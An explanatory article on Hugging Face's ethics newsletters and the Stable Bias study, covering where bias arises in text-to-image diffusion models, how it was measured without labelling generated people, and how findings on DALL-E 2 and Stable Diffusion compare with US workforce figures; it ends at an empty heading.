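# Hugging Face's blog posts and tools on bias in machine learning and text-to-image models

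## The two newsletters and where they say bias comes from

Hugging Face is an American company that runs the Hub, a website where people share machine learning models, datasets and Spaces (interactive demos). Three French entrepreneurs founded it in New York in 2016 to make a chatbot app for teenagers, and it later turned to hosting other people's work. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) reported that the site had more than 18 million users and more than 3 million models, and announced that the chip maker Nvidia had agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (EconoTimes, 2026). The US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to a Reuters report cited in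 *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026).

Hugging Face staff started a newsletter about ethics on the company's blog in September 2022. In *Ethics and Society Newsletter #1* (2022), the writers introduced themselves as the "Ethics and Society regulars", an open group of people from across the company, and planned an issue for every equinox and solstice. They chose not to form a dedicated team because they wanted everyone at the company to share responsibility for the ethics of its work. They also preferred to explain their thinking project by project rather than draw up a global list of values.

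Two newsletter issues dealt with bias, which here means a systematic skew in how a system depicts or treats social groups, including stereotypes and under-representation. The December 2022 issue, which Hugging Face lists on its ethics page as "Let's talk about bias!", covered machine learning in general. The June 2023 issue covered text-to-image systems, which make images from written prompts.

The release of Stable Diffusion, an openly available text-to-image system, made bias in images an urgent concern in 2022. In Vice's *This Tool Lets Anyone See the Bias in AI Image Generators*, Sasha Luccioni, a research scientist at Hugging Face, recalled the reaction when it arrived on the Hub: "we were like oh, crap." She said that no methods existed for detecting bias in such systems, so she and her colleagues began experimenting with the model. As a host of models, Hugging Face also faced a problem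 of scale. Anyone can build on an open model, so bias in a popular one can spread to many products, and by June 2023 people were uploading thousands of text-to-image models to the Hub.

This account of the December 2022 issue relies on later descriptions, chiefly a short recap in Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #4* (2023). The issue argued that there is no single way to develop a machine learning system, and that every step offers a chance to tackle bias: choosing who takes part, defining the task, curating the data, and training the model. The June 2023 issue extended this to image systems and added that the harm depends on how they are used. A graphic designer who sees a skewed picture can change the prompt and try again, but a tool that helps forensic artists sketch suspects could reinforce racial stereotypes where the stakes are much higher. Someone had already built such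 a tool on OpenAI's DALL-E 2.

### How a text-to-image system makes a picture

Developers begin with a large collection of captioned images. OpenAI used hundreds of millions of them for DALL-E 2, according to its *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*. Developers usually filter the collection to remove material they do not want the model to learn. During training, software adds random noise to the images, and a neural network learns to estimate what each image looked like before. Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024) explain in *Bias Begets Bias* that the trained network can then start from pure noise and produce a new image by removing a little noise at a time. Models that work this way are called diffusion models.

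*Stable Diffusion Exposed* (Wu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2023) describes how the prompt guides image generation in Stable Diffusion. A text encoder first turns the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. The denoising network uses this embedding at every step. It works on a compressed version of the image, in what is called the latent space, and a decoder then turns the result into pixels. Version 1.4 uses the text encoder from CLIP, an OpenAI model that places images and text in one numerical space. Versions 2.0 and 2.1 use OpenCLIP, an open counterpart.

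A setting called guidance controls how closely the image follows the prompt. At each step the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the system combines them:

guided prediction = prediction with prompt + *w* × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

A larger *w* makes images follow the prompt more closely but usually reduces their variety. Many systems then run a safety filter on the finished image before the user sees it.

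### The five sources in the June 2023 issue

Hugging Face offered its list of sources as incomplete, and the entries run roughly in the order in which a developer would meet them.

Training data is the most familiar source of bias. A model learns the patterns in its images and captions, so if nearly all the brides in the collection wear white dresses and veils, the model will tend to draw brides that way and leave out, for example, brides in red saris. The newsletter cites earlier studies that found harmful associations in LAION-5B, a web-scraped collection of image-caption pairs, and notes the lack of diversity in DALL-E 2's pictures of CEOs and managers. It also argues that a collection captioned mainly in English probably carries Western values and yields stereotyped pictures of distant cultures. To illustrate this, it compares the images that two systems produced for the prompt "a house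 in Beijing": ERNIE-ViLG, from the Chinese company Baidu, and Stable Diffusion 2.1. The comparison is suggestive, but it covers only one prompt, and the systems differ in more than the language of their captions.

Filtering training data for safety can introduce a skew. The newsletter cites OpenAI on this point, and OpenAI's own post gives the details. OpenAI built classifiers to find violent and sexual images and tuned them to remove too much rather than too little. They removed roughly 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images broke no rule. OpenAI tested the effect on GLIDE, another of its image models, rather than on DALL-E 2. It trained two copies with identical settings, one on the full dataset and one on the filtered dataset. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, and the filtered model produced almost exclusively men.

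OpenAI suspected two causes. The original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, and the classifiers may themselves have been biased. Either would make the filters remove more pictures of women. Consistent with this, filtering cut the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. That gap looks modest beside the change in the CEO pictures, and OpenAI treats the word counts only as a proxy.

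The remedy was to give some of the remaining images more weight in training. Suppose a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Counting each surviving dog twice restores the balance. OpenAI automated this with a classifier that estimates how likely an image is to come from the unfiltered set rather than the filtered one. An image with a probability of 0.8 is four times as likely to come from the unfiltered set, so it gets a weight of 4. After reweighting, the changes in the frequency of "man" and "woman" shrank to about 1%. Reweighting only undoes the filter's contribution, so the skew of the original data remains. For its next system, OpenAI changed the filters themselves. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* describes looser broad filters for sexual and violent imagery, partly to reduce the bias against generating women.

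The newsletter's third entry covers inference, the stage at which a trained model produces images, and focuses on CLIP. Hugging Face describes well-documented biases in CLIP around age, gender and race or ethnicity, including a tendency to treat images labelled white, middle-aged and male as the default. When a prompt doesn't specify gender or ethnicity, a system that uses CLIP to interpret it may produce an image of a white man.

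The newsletter covers the latent space in less detail. Its writers mention early attempts to steer generation along directions such as gender, and they show pictures of firefighters from one such method, Fair Diffusion, which aims at more representative results. But this method is a remedy for bias, and the writers do not explain how bias would arise in the latent space. They call for more work on how that space is structured.

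The last item on the list is output filters. According to the newsletter, people who probed Stable Diffusion's safety filter found that it mostly catches sexual content and misses violent, gory or otherwise disturbing images. This gap in coverage is not obviously a bias in the sense used here. A filter would skew the results between groups if it blocked harmless pictures of women more often than harmless pictures of men, which is close to what OpenAI suspected of its training-data filters. The newsletter gives no evidence on whether output filters do this.

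### Later evidence on text embeddings

Researchers have since tested the claim about CLIP more closely. Wu and colleagues ran three versions of Stable Diffusion on sets of three prompts. For each set, they took a caption containing "person" or "people" and no other word for a human being, then made a feminine copy with "woman" and a masculine copy with "man". All three prompts started from the same random noise, so only the gender word differed. They then compared the neutral version with each gendered one by cosine similarity, a score that reaches 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The figures below come from 418 such sets, with five images for each prompt.

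| Stable Diffusion version | Text embedding: neutral and masculine | Text embedding: neutral and feminine | After denoising: neutral and masculine | After denoising: neutral and feminine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.931 | 0.909 | 0.798 | 0.770 |
| 2.0 | 0.982 | 0.980 | 0.790 | 0.767 |
| 2.1 | 0.982 | 0.980 | 0.782 | 0.755 |

"Person" is closer to "man" in every row, and the finished images follow the same pattern. Wu and colleagues conclude that gender bias originates in the text embedding and persists through the rest of the process. That is a natural reading for version 1.4, but it is less secure for the later versions, where the gap in the text embedding falls from 0.022 to 0.002 while the gap after denoising barely changes. The comparison is loose because scores from different encoders do not share a scale, but the denoising network could be adding a skew of its own. That would give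 some support to the newsletter's thin entry on the latent space.

The same study also found gender differences in the objects that the model added unprompted, while objects named in the prompt mostly appeared at similar rates whichever gender word it contained. On a scale from 0 (appearing only with feminine prompts) to 1 (only with masculine ones), a baseball team scored 0.91, a child 0.31 and a family 0.11 in version 2.0's images for one set of captions.

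Measurements on a finished model cannot separate a skewed embedding from skewed training data, since Stable Diffusion has both. Kuchlous and colleagues first addressed this problem with a proof. If the embeddings of "nurse" and "woman nurse" are at most ε/(*L*√*T*) apart, the total variation distance between the distributions of images they produce is at most ε. This distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap, so a small ε means the two prompts produce nearly the same range of images. Here *T* is the length of the denoising process, and *L* limits how sharply the network's output can change when the embedding changes. A model that places "nurse" extremely close to "woman nurse" will therefore draw few male nurses. The researchers concede that the required closeness is extreme, so their case depends largely on their experiment.

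The researchers trained a small diffusion model from scratch on 36,000 synthetic images of nurses, philosophers and generic people, with 6,000 men and 6,000 women in each category. They paired this balanced data with an older set of word embeddings in which "nurse" is closer to "woman" (a similarity of 0.441, against 0.255 for "man") and "philosopher" is closer to "man" (0.290, against 0.176 for "woman"). Two reviewers discarded unusable pictures from the model's output and sorted the rest.

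Women made up 59.6% of the nurses (109 images), 44.6% of the philosophers (130) and 50.4% of the generic people (139), which is the direction the embedding predicts. These samples are small. The 95% interval for philosophers runs from about 36% to 53%, so that result alone is compatible with an even split, but the 15-point difference between nurses and philosophers is harder to put down to chance. The experiment is decent evidence that an embedding can skew a model by itself, though it did not use CLIP, and it provides little evidence of how much of the skew in a commercial system comes from the embedding.

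### A source missing from the list

The newsletter's entry on inference covers only CLIP. Developers and users also choose the number of denoising steps, the strength of the guidance and the amount of fresh noise added along the way, normally for speed and picture quality. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these choices affect bias when the trained model stays the same.

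They measured the share of images that match the stereotype. They began with small models and datasets whose skew they knew exactly, including handwritten digits with a usual background colour for each digit, and faces in which 95% of the young people were women and 95% of the old people were men. Stronger guidance raised the share of stereotyped images, from below the share in the training data at low settings to above it at high settings. The number of steps had a similar effect, at least when the process included some fresh noise.

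They then gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and used another AI model to label each person as male or not. As the number of steps rose from 6 to 250, the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, so women fell from about one lawyer in 20 to about one in 77. Scores for picture quality levelled off early, so the later steps increased the bias with little visible improvement.

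Roos and colleagues do not call the lawyer result amplification, because they had no reliable figure for the share of men among lawyers in the training data. The training captions are much more detailed than a short test prompt, which makes a fair baseline hard to construct. The cause of the result is also unsettled. The researchers suggest that using few steps produces numerical errors early on, which push some images away from the typical case and towards rarer ones. But in the small models, the number of steps mattered only when the process added fresh noise, and the lawyer figures come from a setting without it.

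A bias figure for a model means little without the settings used to produce it, and two models tested at different step counts may give different results for that reason alone. Changing the settings can reduce bias only to a limited extent, since about 95% of the lawyers were men even at the most favourable step count.

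## How Stable Bias measures bias without labelling the people in the images

The lawyer test relied on an AI model to label each generated person as male or not. In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) set out to measure bias without that step. Luccioni wrote the paper with Margaret Mitchell and Yacine Jernite, also of Hugging Face, and Christopher Akiki of Leipzig University. They released the first version in March 2023 and presented a revised version at the machine learning conference NeurIPS later that year.

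Stable Bias objects to labels because a generated person has no gender or ethnicity. Researchers can ask people in photographs how they identify, but they cannot ask a generated person. Appearance does not establish a real person's gender or ethnicity either, because these are social categories without clear boundaries, and some people describe themselves differently from one census to the next. Fixed labels also tend to spread, because models trained on labelled data learn the same categories.

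Viewers still see men and women, or white and Black people, in these pictures, and the harm comes from what they see. Stable Bias therefore looks for patterns across many images. For example, it compares a system's pictures of CEOs with the pictures that systems produce when a prompt explicitly requests a white man. In a plain-language guide to the project, Hugging Face stresses that the people in the pictures only "look like" members of a group.

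### The prompts and the two datasets

Every prompt follows the pattern "Photo portrait of a [X] [Y]". The researchers chose this opening because it gave more realistic results than the others they tried, such as "Photo of" and "Close up of". They ran the prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL-E 2, so they could compare two versions of an open system with each other and with a closed one.

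The Identities dataset comes from prompts such as "Photo portrait of a Latinx woman at work". Four options for gender ("man", "woman", "non-binary person" and the unspecified "person") and 17 for ethnicity, including leaving it out, make 68 prompts. Each system generated ten images per prompt, which gives 680 images per system and 2,040 in all. The words "at work" make these images easier to compare with pictures of occupations, which often show a workplace.

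The prompts for the Professions dataset name an occupation but no gender or ethnicity. In the March version, the researchers took 150 occupations from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) and used each one alone and with each of 20 adjectives, as in "Photo portrait of a compassionate CEO". Three systems each generated ten images for each of the 3,150 prompts, for a total of 94,500 images. The Identities dataset brings the paper's total to 96,540.

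Eleven of the adjectives are masculine-coded, such as "ambitious" and "stubborn", and nine are feminine-coded, such as "gentle" and "supportive". Both sets come from research on job advertisements by Danielle Gaucher, Justin Friesen and Aaron Kay. Hugging Face's *Diffusion Bias Explorer* explains that the coding reflects how appealing men and women found job descriptions containing the words, and how strongly they felt they would belong in the job.

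The NeurIPS version has 146 occupations and no longer mentions the adjectives when describing the prompts. But Luccioni and colleagues count 210 images per system for "laboratory technician", which is ten for each of 21 prompts, and their caption statistics are identical to those in the March version. The later results therefore probably still include the images made with adjectives. If so, they average over many moods and temperaments, and may differ from what a user gets by typing the occupation alone.

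### Counting gendered words

The first method turns the images into text. One AI model captions each image, and another, Salesforce's BLIP, answers the question "What word best describes this person's appearance?" with a word or short phrase. The researchers then count how often words such as "woman" and "man" appear for each occupation.

Neither model has to pick from a list, so many outputs contain no gendered word. About 98% of the captions had one, but only 46% of BLIP's answers did. The percentages of women and men cover only the outputs with a gendered word, which can leave few to count. For pictures of doctors, BLIP's answer named the profession about 70% of the time. No caption used "non-binary", and fewer than 1% used a neutral term such as "person", so in practice the method detects two genders.

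The captioning models have biases of their own. Earlier research found that such models associate women with shopping and men with snowboarding, and that they write worse captions for pictures of people with darker skin. If a model tends to write "man" when a picture shows overalls, the count will exaggerate the number of male mechanics. The researchers say they could not control for this. They treat the text as one piece of evidence among several and compare the outputs of more than one model.

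That comparison offers limited protection because the captioning model and BLIP share training data from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and can make the same mistakes as a result. BLIP's training data also included VQA 2.0, a question-answering dataset. In its June 2023 newsletter, Hugging Face listed both datasets among those in which researchers had found biases and harmful associations.

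### Grouping the images into regions

The second method compares images directly and covers ethnicity as well as gender. It has three steps.

1. BLIP turns each image into an embedding. The software processes the appearance question together with the image, which yields a list of numbers for each word of the question, and the researchers average these lists. They found that this focused the embedding on the person in the picture.
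2. An algorithm sorts the 2,040 Identities images into groups by similarity. It repeatedly merges the groups that are most alike, using a rule that keeps variation within each group low. The researchers then fold the smallest groups into their nearest neighbours until 12, 24 or 48 regions remain. The main results in the NeurIPS version use 24.
3. Each Professions image goes to the region whose centre is most similar to it.

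The words in the prompts that produced a region's images indicate what the region represents. In one of the 12 regions, 53% of the images came from prompts with "woman", and the most common ethnicity terms were "African-American" (33%) and "Black" (31%). Because no region is assigned a gender or ethnicity in advance, a region can capture a combination, such as Black women, that separate counts of women and of Black people would miss. One group can also occupy several regions. In the 48-region version, two regions have "Latinx" and "woman" as their most common terms, but the people in them differ in skin tone and hair type.

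Regions built from a system's own pictures reflect its stereotypes. One region that Hugging Face describes contains only people in large traditional headdresses, and its images come mainly from prompts that name Native Americans. A picture of a Native American accountant in a suit would probably be assigned to a different region. In another region, more than 80% of the images came from "non-binary" prompts, and the people have similar glasses and haircuts, so a picture of an accountant might be assigned there just because of the glasses.

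Hugging Face treats such regions as useful evidence of how the systems depict these groups, and points to two other regions with Native American prompts whose images look more like contemporary professionals. This is a fair defence of using the regions to find stereotypes. It is less convincing as a defence of using them for counting, because a group that the systems draw mainly as a caricature will be hard to detect in ordinary pictures of people at work.

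Some regions have no clear social meaning. Hugging Face uses one that combines "Pacific Islander", "Indigenous American" and "Latino" to illustrate the limits of linking visual features to ethnicity. In the March version's 12-region setting, DALL-E 2 generated 69% of the images in a similar mixed region, although each system supplied a third of the Identities dataset. Another region has no DALL-E 2 images. The regions therefore partly reflect each system's visual style, which complicates comparisons between systems.

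### Measuring variety with entropy

To summarise how widely the images spread, Luccioni and colleagues calculate entropy:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of images in region *i*, and the sum runs over all the regions. If every image falls in one region, *H* is 0. If the images spread evenly over 12 regions, *H* reaches its maximum of log₂ 12, or about 3.58.

The table works through the formula for DALL-E 2's Professions images with 12 regions.

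| Most common prompt terms in the region | Share of images (%) | Contribution to entropy |
|---|---|---|
| man; White | 74.0 | 0.321 |
| woman; Latinx | 13.1 | 0.384 |
| non-binary; White | 5.8 | 0.238 |
| man; Pacific Islander | 3.3 | 0.162 |
| non-binary; First Nations | 1.6 | 0.095 |
| man; South Asian | 1.5 | 0.091 |
| man; African-American | 0.4 | 0.032 |
| woman; African-American | 0.1 | 0.010 |

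These contributions add up to about 1.33. The other four regions share the remaining 0.2% of images and add about 0.02, which brings the total to roughly 1.35. The paper reports 1.36, and rounding in the published shares can explain the difference. A system that spread its images evenly over about 2.6 regions (2 to the power of 1.36) would have the same entropy.

DALL-E 2's Identities images score 3.35 on the same scale. This score is a more useful comparison than the theoretical maximum because it reflects the variety the system produces when prompts ask for it. When prompts name only an occupation, sometimes with an adjective, the score drops to 1.36.

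The score depends on the embedding. With CLIP embeddings and 12 regions, DALL-E 2's Professions images score 1.95 instead of 1.36. The researchers prefer BLIP because it keeps images from the same identity prompt closer together. They tested this by measuring the entropy of each prompt's images across the regions, which is lower when the images are less scattered. With 12 regions, the average entropy was 1.10 for BLIP and 1.3 for CLIP.

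Entropy also doesn't depend on which regions contain the most images. The score would be the same if 74% of the images resembled Black women and 0.1% resembled white men. The researchers therefore report the make-up of the largest regions alongside the score.

### What counts as unbiased

Measuring bias requires a standard for what an unbiased system would produce. In the March version, Luccioni and colleagues state two norms: a system's images should be diverse overall, and the mix of people should not depend on the occupation. A system that drew only women as nurses and only men as mechanics could satisfy the first norm but would fail the second. A system that drew white men in nine of every ten pictures, whatever the job, would fail the first norm but satisfy the second.

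Entropy measures diversity against an even spread over the regions, which is an odd ideal. The number of regions a group occupies depends partly on the list of prompts, which includes four terms for Native Americans ("Native American", "American Indian", "Indigenous American" and "First Nations") and only two for Black people. With 12 regions, those four terms account for at least 98% of the images in two of them. A perfect score would require a sixth of all pictures of workers to fall in these two regions, far more than the share of Native Americans in the US workforce. The March norm requires only diversity, not equal shares, so entropy is better suited to comparing systems than to grading one on its own.

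Some later work does aim for equal shares. *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) presents a method that groups similar images in an embedding space, again without human labels, and steers generation towards an even spread across the groups. This leaves open the same question of which groups should count equally.

The norm of independence from occupation rests on the assumption that viewers should learn nothing about who does a job from its title. This suits a company that doesn't want its stock photographs to discourage anyone from a career. But a system fails by this norm if it accurately reflects a workforce in which most nurses are women.

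The NeurIPS version relies more heavily on BLS figures, which the March version had already used for comparison. Luccioni and colleagues rank the occupations by their share of women workers and divide them into five groups of 29 or 30. The average share of women runs from 7.5% in the lowest group to 86.8% in the highest. They also rank the occupations by their share of Black workers, which runs from 4.7% to 22.1%. For each group, they compare the BLS average with the share of images in regions associated with "woman" or "Black".

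Comparing the images with BLS figures shows whether a system reduces, reproduces or exaggerates the imbalances in the US workforce. The comparison treats today's workforce as a reference point, though not necessarily as the ideal. A system cannot match the BLS figures and also meet the norm of independence, because real occupations differ in who does them. A picture library meant to widen access to careers would need a different standard from one meant to depict the present accurately.

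The BLS comparison also reintroduces labels to some extent. The researchers argue that placing an image in a region differs from assigning it an identity, since each region contains images from several gender and ethnicity prompts. That holds for the entropy score. But the comparison with women's share of the workforce classifies each region, and therefore every image in it, as "woman" or not. The published result still describes groups of images, but the calculation is closer to labelling than the method's description suggests.

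The sorting is also rough. A region counts as "Black" if that word is among its four most common ethnicity terms. Three of the ten large regions that the paper summarises qualify, with 3.1%, 2.7% and 1.9% of the Professions images. The most common ethnicity term in the largest of the three is "Southeast Asian", so counting all its images as Black inflates the Black share, although some figures whom viewers would see as Black may fall in other regions.

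### Categories from one country

The researchers started with a list of ethnicity terms from the US census and added synonyms. They acknowledge that these terms suit North America better than other parts of the world, and that their gender terms leave out words relevant to transgender people and to gender outside the United States. Hugging Face's guide to the regions, *Identity Representation in Diffusion Models*, warns that some users may not find themselves represented.

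The researchers also state that none of them has a primary academic background in the social sciences relevant to gender and ethnicity, and that they lack first-hand experience of many of the identities they studied. They suggest extending the work to other cultures, to age and to visible signs of religion. Another team could in principle do this by replacing the prompt terms and building new regions. The BLS comparison would be harder to transfer, since it needs national statistics on who works in each occupation.

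### Hidden changes to DALL-E 2's prompts

The study assumes that each image was generated from the prompt the researchers wrote, which may be false for DALL-E 2. In July 2022, OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique for prompts that describe a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". OpenAI reported that after the change, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds.

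OpenAI did not explain how the technique worked, but users soon found clues. According to New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts* (2022), Richard Zhang of Adobe Research asked for a person holding a sign and ended the prompt with the words "that says". The system drew a Black woman with a sign reading "BLACK". An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed that the company added a race and gender to "underspecified" prompts, "with weights based on the world's population". The world's population is another benchmark, and it would give different targets from the US workforce.

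"Photo portrait of a CEO" is the kind of prompt that OpenAI described. Luccioni and colleagues could use DALL-E 2 only through OpenAI's API, so they could not check for added words or filters, or confirm that the model stayed the same from day to day. They state this limitation and assume in their comparison that the prompts reached the models unchanged.

If OpenAI did alter the prompts, it did so to make the results more diverse, so the change probably doesn't explain DALL-E 2's low entropy. The score can still be a fair measurement of the whole system that customers used at the time, but because the prompts may have been altered, it can't be used to determine how biased the underlying image model was.

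## What Stable Bias found and how the findings have held up

All three systems underrepresented women in images of workers, compared with the US workforce. Luccioni and colleagues found that women made up 38.0% of the gendered captions for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 33.5% for Stable Diffusion 2 and 20.0% for DALL-E 2. In BLS figures, women average 47.0% across the same occupations. BLIP's one-word answers gave similar shares of 37.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. These scores describe systems from 2022 that newer ones have since replaced.

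The gap was widest for clerks, where women's share of the captions was 57 percentage points below the BLS figure. Data entry keyers (55 points) and real estate brokers (52) came next. For singers, cleaners and dispatchers, women's share of the captions was higher than the BLS figure. A few of the BLS matches look wrong. The study lists hosts as 100% men and waitresses as 100% women, which probably reflects the job titles rather than a count of workers. Such errors matter for single occupations but barely change an average over 146.

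### Reproducing or exaggerating the workforce

The comparison by fifths of occupations shows where each system copies or worsens an existing imbalance. The columns for the three systems give the share of images in regions associated with "woman".

| Occupations, ranked by share of women | BLS (%) | Stable Diffusion 1.4 (%) | Stable Diffusion 2 (%) | DALL-E 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 7.5 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
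| Second | 26.5 | 15.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| Middle | 47.1 | 32.2 | 23.1 | 6.0 |
| Fourth | 68.4 | 54.3 | 46.3 | 21.6 |
| Highest fifth | 86.8 | 83.0 | 78.3 | 56.3 |

A system that reproduces the workforce would match the BLS column. Stable Diffusion 1.4 comes close to this in the lowest and highest fifths, but in the middle fifth, where the workforce is almost balanced, it shows a clear majority of men. DALL-E 2 goes much further and shows almost no women in jobs where they are about half the workers. DALL-E 2 also reduces the female majority in the highest fifth, but only because it favours men in every kind of job.

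Averaged over the five groups, the shares from the region results are 38.6%, 33.6% and 17.6%, within about two and a half points of the caption figures. Different models produced the captions and the regions, so the gender result is unlikely to come from a quirk of one tool, although the two models share some training data.

Group averages can hide exaggeration in single occupations. Women make up 90.0% of receptionists in the BLS figures, but with 12 regions, at least 97.6% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's images of receptionists fell in regions where "woman" was the most common gender term.

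For ethnicity, the two versions of Stable Diffusion roughly followed the workforce. The share of version 1.4's images in regions associated with "Black" rose from 6.6% for the occupations with the fewest Black workers (4.7% in BLS figures) to 16.8% for those with the most (22.1%). DALL-E 2's share stayed between 3.4% and 5.3% across occupations. Even that may be an overestimate, because the study labels regions as "Black" loosely. When the study used 12 regions, the two most clearly associated with Black people held only 0.5% of DALL-E 2's images.

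### Variety, adjectives and pay

Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced the most varied workers and DALL-E 2 the least varied. With 12 regions, Luccioni and colleagues measured an entropy of 2.30 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.86 for Stable Diffusion 2 and 1.36 for DALL-E 2. The Stable Diffusion scores are equivalent to an even spread over about 4.9 and 3.6 regions. The order stayed the same with CLIP embeddings and with 48 regions. On the Identities images, both versions of Stable Diffusion scored about as high as DALL-E 2, so all three systems could generate varied people on request but did not do so by default.

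Hugging Face links the ranking to heavier filtering of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL-E 2. That fits OpenAI's experiment, in which filtering made the CEO pictures more male. But the three systems differ in other ways, including their training data and text encoders, so the ranking alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

Adjectives shifted the results in a stereotyped direction. Across the three systems, 54.2% of the images for "compassionate" fell in regions where "man" was the most common gender term, compared with 78.4% for "unreasonable" and 78.2% for "intellectual". The average was about 71% for the masculine-coded adjectives and about 64% for the eight feminine-coded ones with published combined figures. The coding is only a rough guide, since "modest" (feminine-coded, 71.1%) had a higher share than "assertive" (masculine-coded, 63.8%). Both averages are well above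 half, so the default towards men was stronger than the effect of the adjective.

The study's project page compares three occupations in mental health and social care. Women make up 74.9% to 83.6% of the workforce in each, but pay differs.

| Occupation | Median hourly pay | Images in regions associated with "White" and "man" |
|---|---|---|
| Social assistant | $18 | 10.5% |
| Social worker | $24 | 22.1% |
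| Psychologist | $39 | 49.8% |

Hugging Face concludes that fairness evaluations should include socioeconomic factors. Its example is striking because the three workforces have such similar gender make-ups, but three hand-picked occupations can't establish a general rule. Pay clearly isn't the only influence. Roofers and tractor operators earn less than psychologists, yet at least 98% of their images fall in the main region for "White" and "man" when the images are divided into 12 regions.

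For *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023), Bloomberg used Stable Diffusion to generate about 5,100 images covering seven well-paid jobs, seven poorly paid jobs and three terms related to crime. The images of well-paid jobs mostly showed lighter-skinned people, while darker-skinned people were more common in images of jobs such as fast-food worker. Women made up about 3% of the judges in the generated images, compared with 34% of judges in the United States. Bloomberg sorted individual images by skin tone and apparent gender, which Stable Bias avoids. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement strengthens the case that Stable Diffusion linked high status with light skin and men.

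### Customised versions of Stable Diffusion

Luccioni and colleagues tested 11 more systems from the most downloaded on the Hub. All started from a Stable Diffusion model, but further training had made their outputs differ. In the middle fifth of occupations, the share of images in regions associated with "woman" ranged from 16.1% for Stable Diffusion 2.1 to 61.2% for a customised model called DreamShaper.

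DreamShaper exceeded the BLS share of women in all five groups. Yet even for the occupations with the most Black workers, only 3.7% of its images fell in regions associated with "Black", compared with 18.0% for Stable Diffusion 1.5. A developer who checked only gender would have missed this. It also means that a base model's bias score is a poor guide to bias in the models built from it.

### "White men 97% of the time"

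In the study's best-known result, over 97% of DALL-E 2's images for both "CEO" and "director" fell in a single one of the study's 12 regions, which Luccioni and colleagues described as mostly "white" and "man". The exact figures were 98.1% and 97.6%, or 206 and 205 images if each occupation had 210. MIT Technology Review reported that DALL-E 2 "generated white men 97% of the time" for such prompts, as quoted in href.leiden.digital's *See how biased AI image models are*.

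That wording turns a measure of similarity into a count of people. In the Identities dataset, 55.6% of the region's images came from prompts with "man" and 42.1% from prompts that said only "person". About 85% came from prompts that said "White" or "Caucasian" or named no ethnicity, and most of the rest said "Hispanic", "Latino" or "Latinx". Stable Bias therefore found that almost all of DALL-E 2's images of CEOs resembled those the three systems produced when asked for a white man or for a person with no further description.

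None of the captions for DALL-E 2's images of CEOs described a woman, which supports the claim about men. The claim about whiteness is less well supported, partly because the study's prompts had no term for Middle Eastern people. A picture of a Middle Eastern man would therefore have been assigned to whichever region looked most similar.

The number also depends on how many regions the researchers divide the images into. On the project page, which uses 24 regions, Hugging Face reports that 87.7% of DALL-E 2's CEO images fell in two regions associated with "man", "White" and "Caucasian", compared with 78.1% for Stable Diffusion 2 and 43.3% for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The two DALL-E 2 figures are consistent because a finer division moves some images from a broad region to more specific ones.

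The pattern was not limited to positions of authority. With 12 regions, all of DALL-E 2's images of truck drivers and machinists fell in the same region as its images of CEOs, as did 97.6% of its images of accountants. Because women are 62% of accountants but 29.1% of CEOs in the BLS figures, the images of accountants misrepresented the workforce more than the images of CEOs did.

### Whether the models amplify their training data

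The project page says that machine learning models "encode and amplify" the biases in their training data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, tested the second half of that idea. They compared images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 with training images for 62 occupations, using CLIP to label each person as male or female. For each occupation they calculated:

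amplification = |*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|

Here *G* is the percentage of women in the generated images and *T* is the percentage in the training images. If women are 25% of the engineers in the training images and 10% of those in the generated images, amplification is 40 − 25, or 15 points.

The result depended on which training captions they used for the comparison. These are the averages for version 1.4.

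| Text used for the comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All training captions naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the test prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |

The main reason is that people tend to mention gender when it is unusual for the job. Captions stated the gender of 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. A test prompt that says just "mechanic" therefore resembles the captions of mostly male pictures, and the model generates mostly men. Comparing its output with all the mechanics in the training data overstates how much bias the model added.

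This objection doesn't affect the comparison with BLS figures. Seshadri and colleagues note that comparing a model with its training data is different from comparing it with the real world. A user who types "mechanic" gets the skewed picture either way. Their result weakens the explanation that the model itself greatly intensifies the stereotypes it learned. It also suggests rewriting training captions to look more like the prompts people use, as a remedy.

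Some amplification remained unexplained, and the amount depended on the prompt's wording. After the captions were matched and gender words removed, average amplification was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of a" but 8.72 for "A portrait photo of a". In the same study, "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly images of men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly images of women. Stable Bias used similar wording to the portrait prompts, "Photo portrait of a", so its percentages may describe portrait prompts better than requests for pictures of people at work in general.

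### What studies of newer systems report

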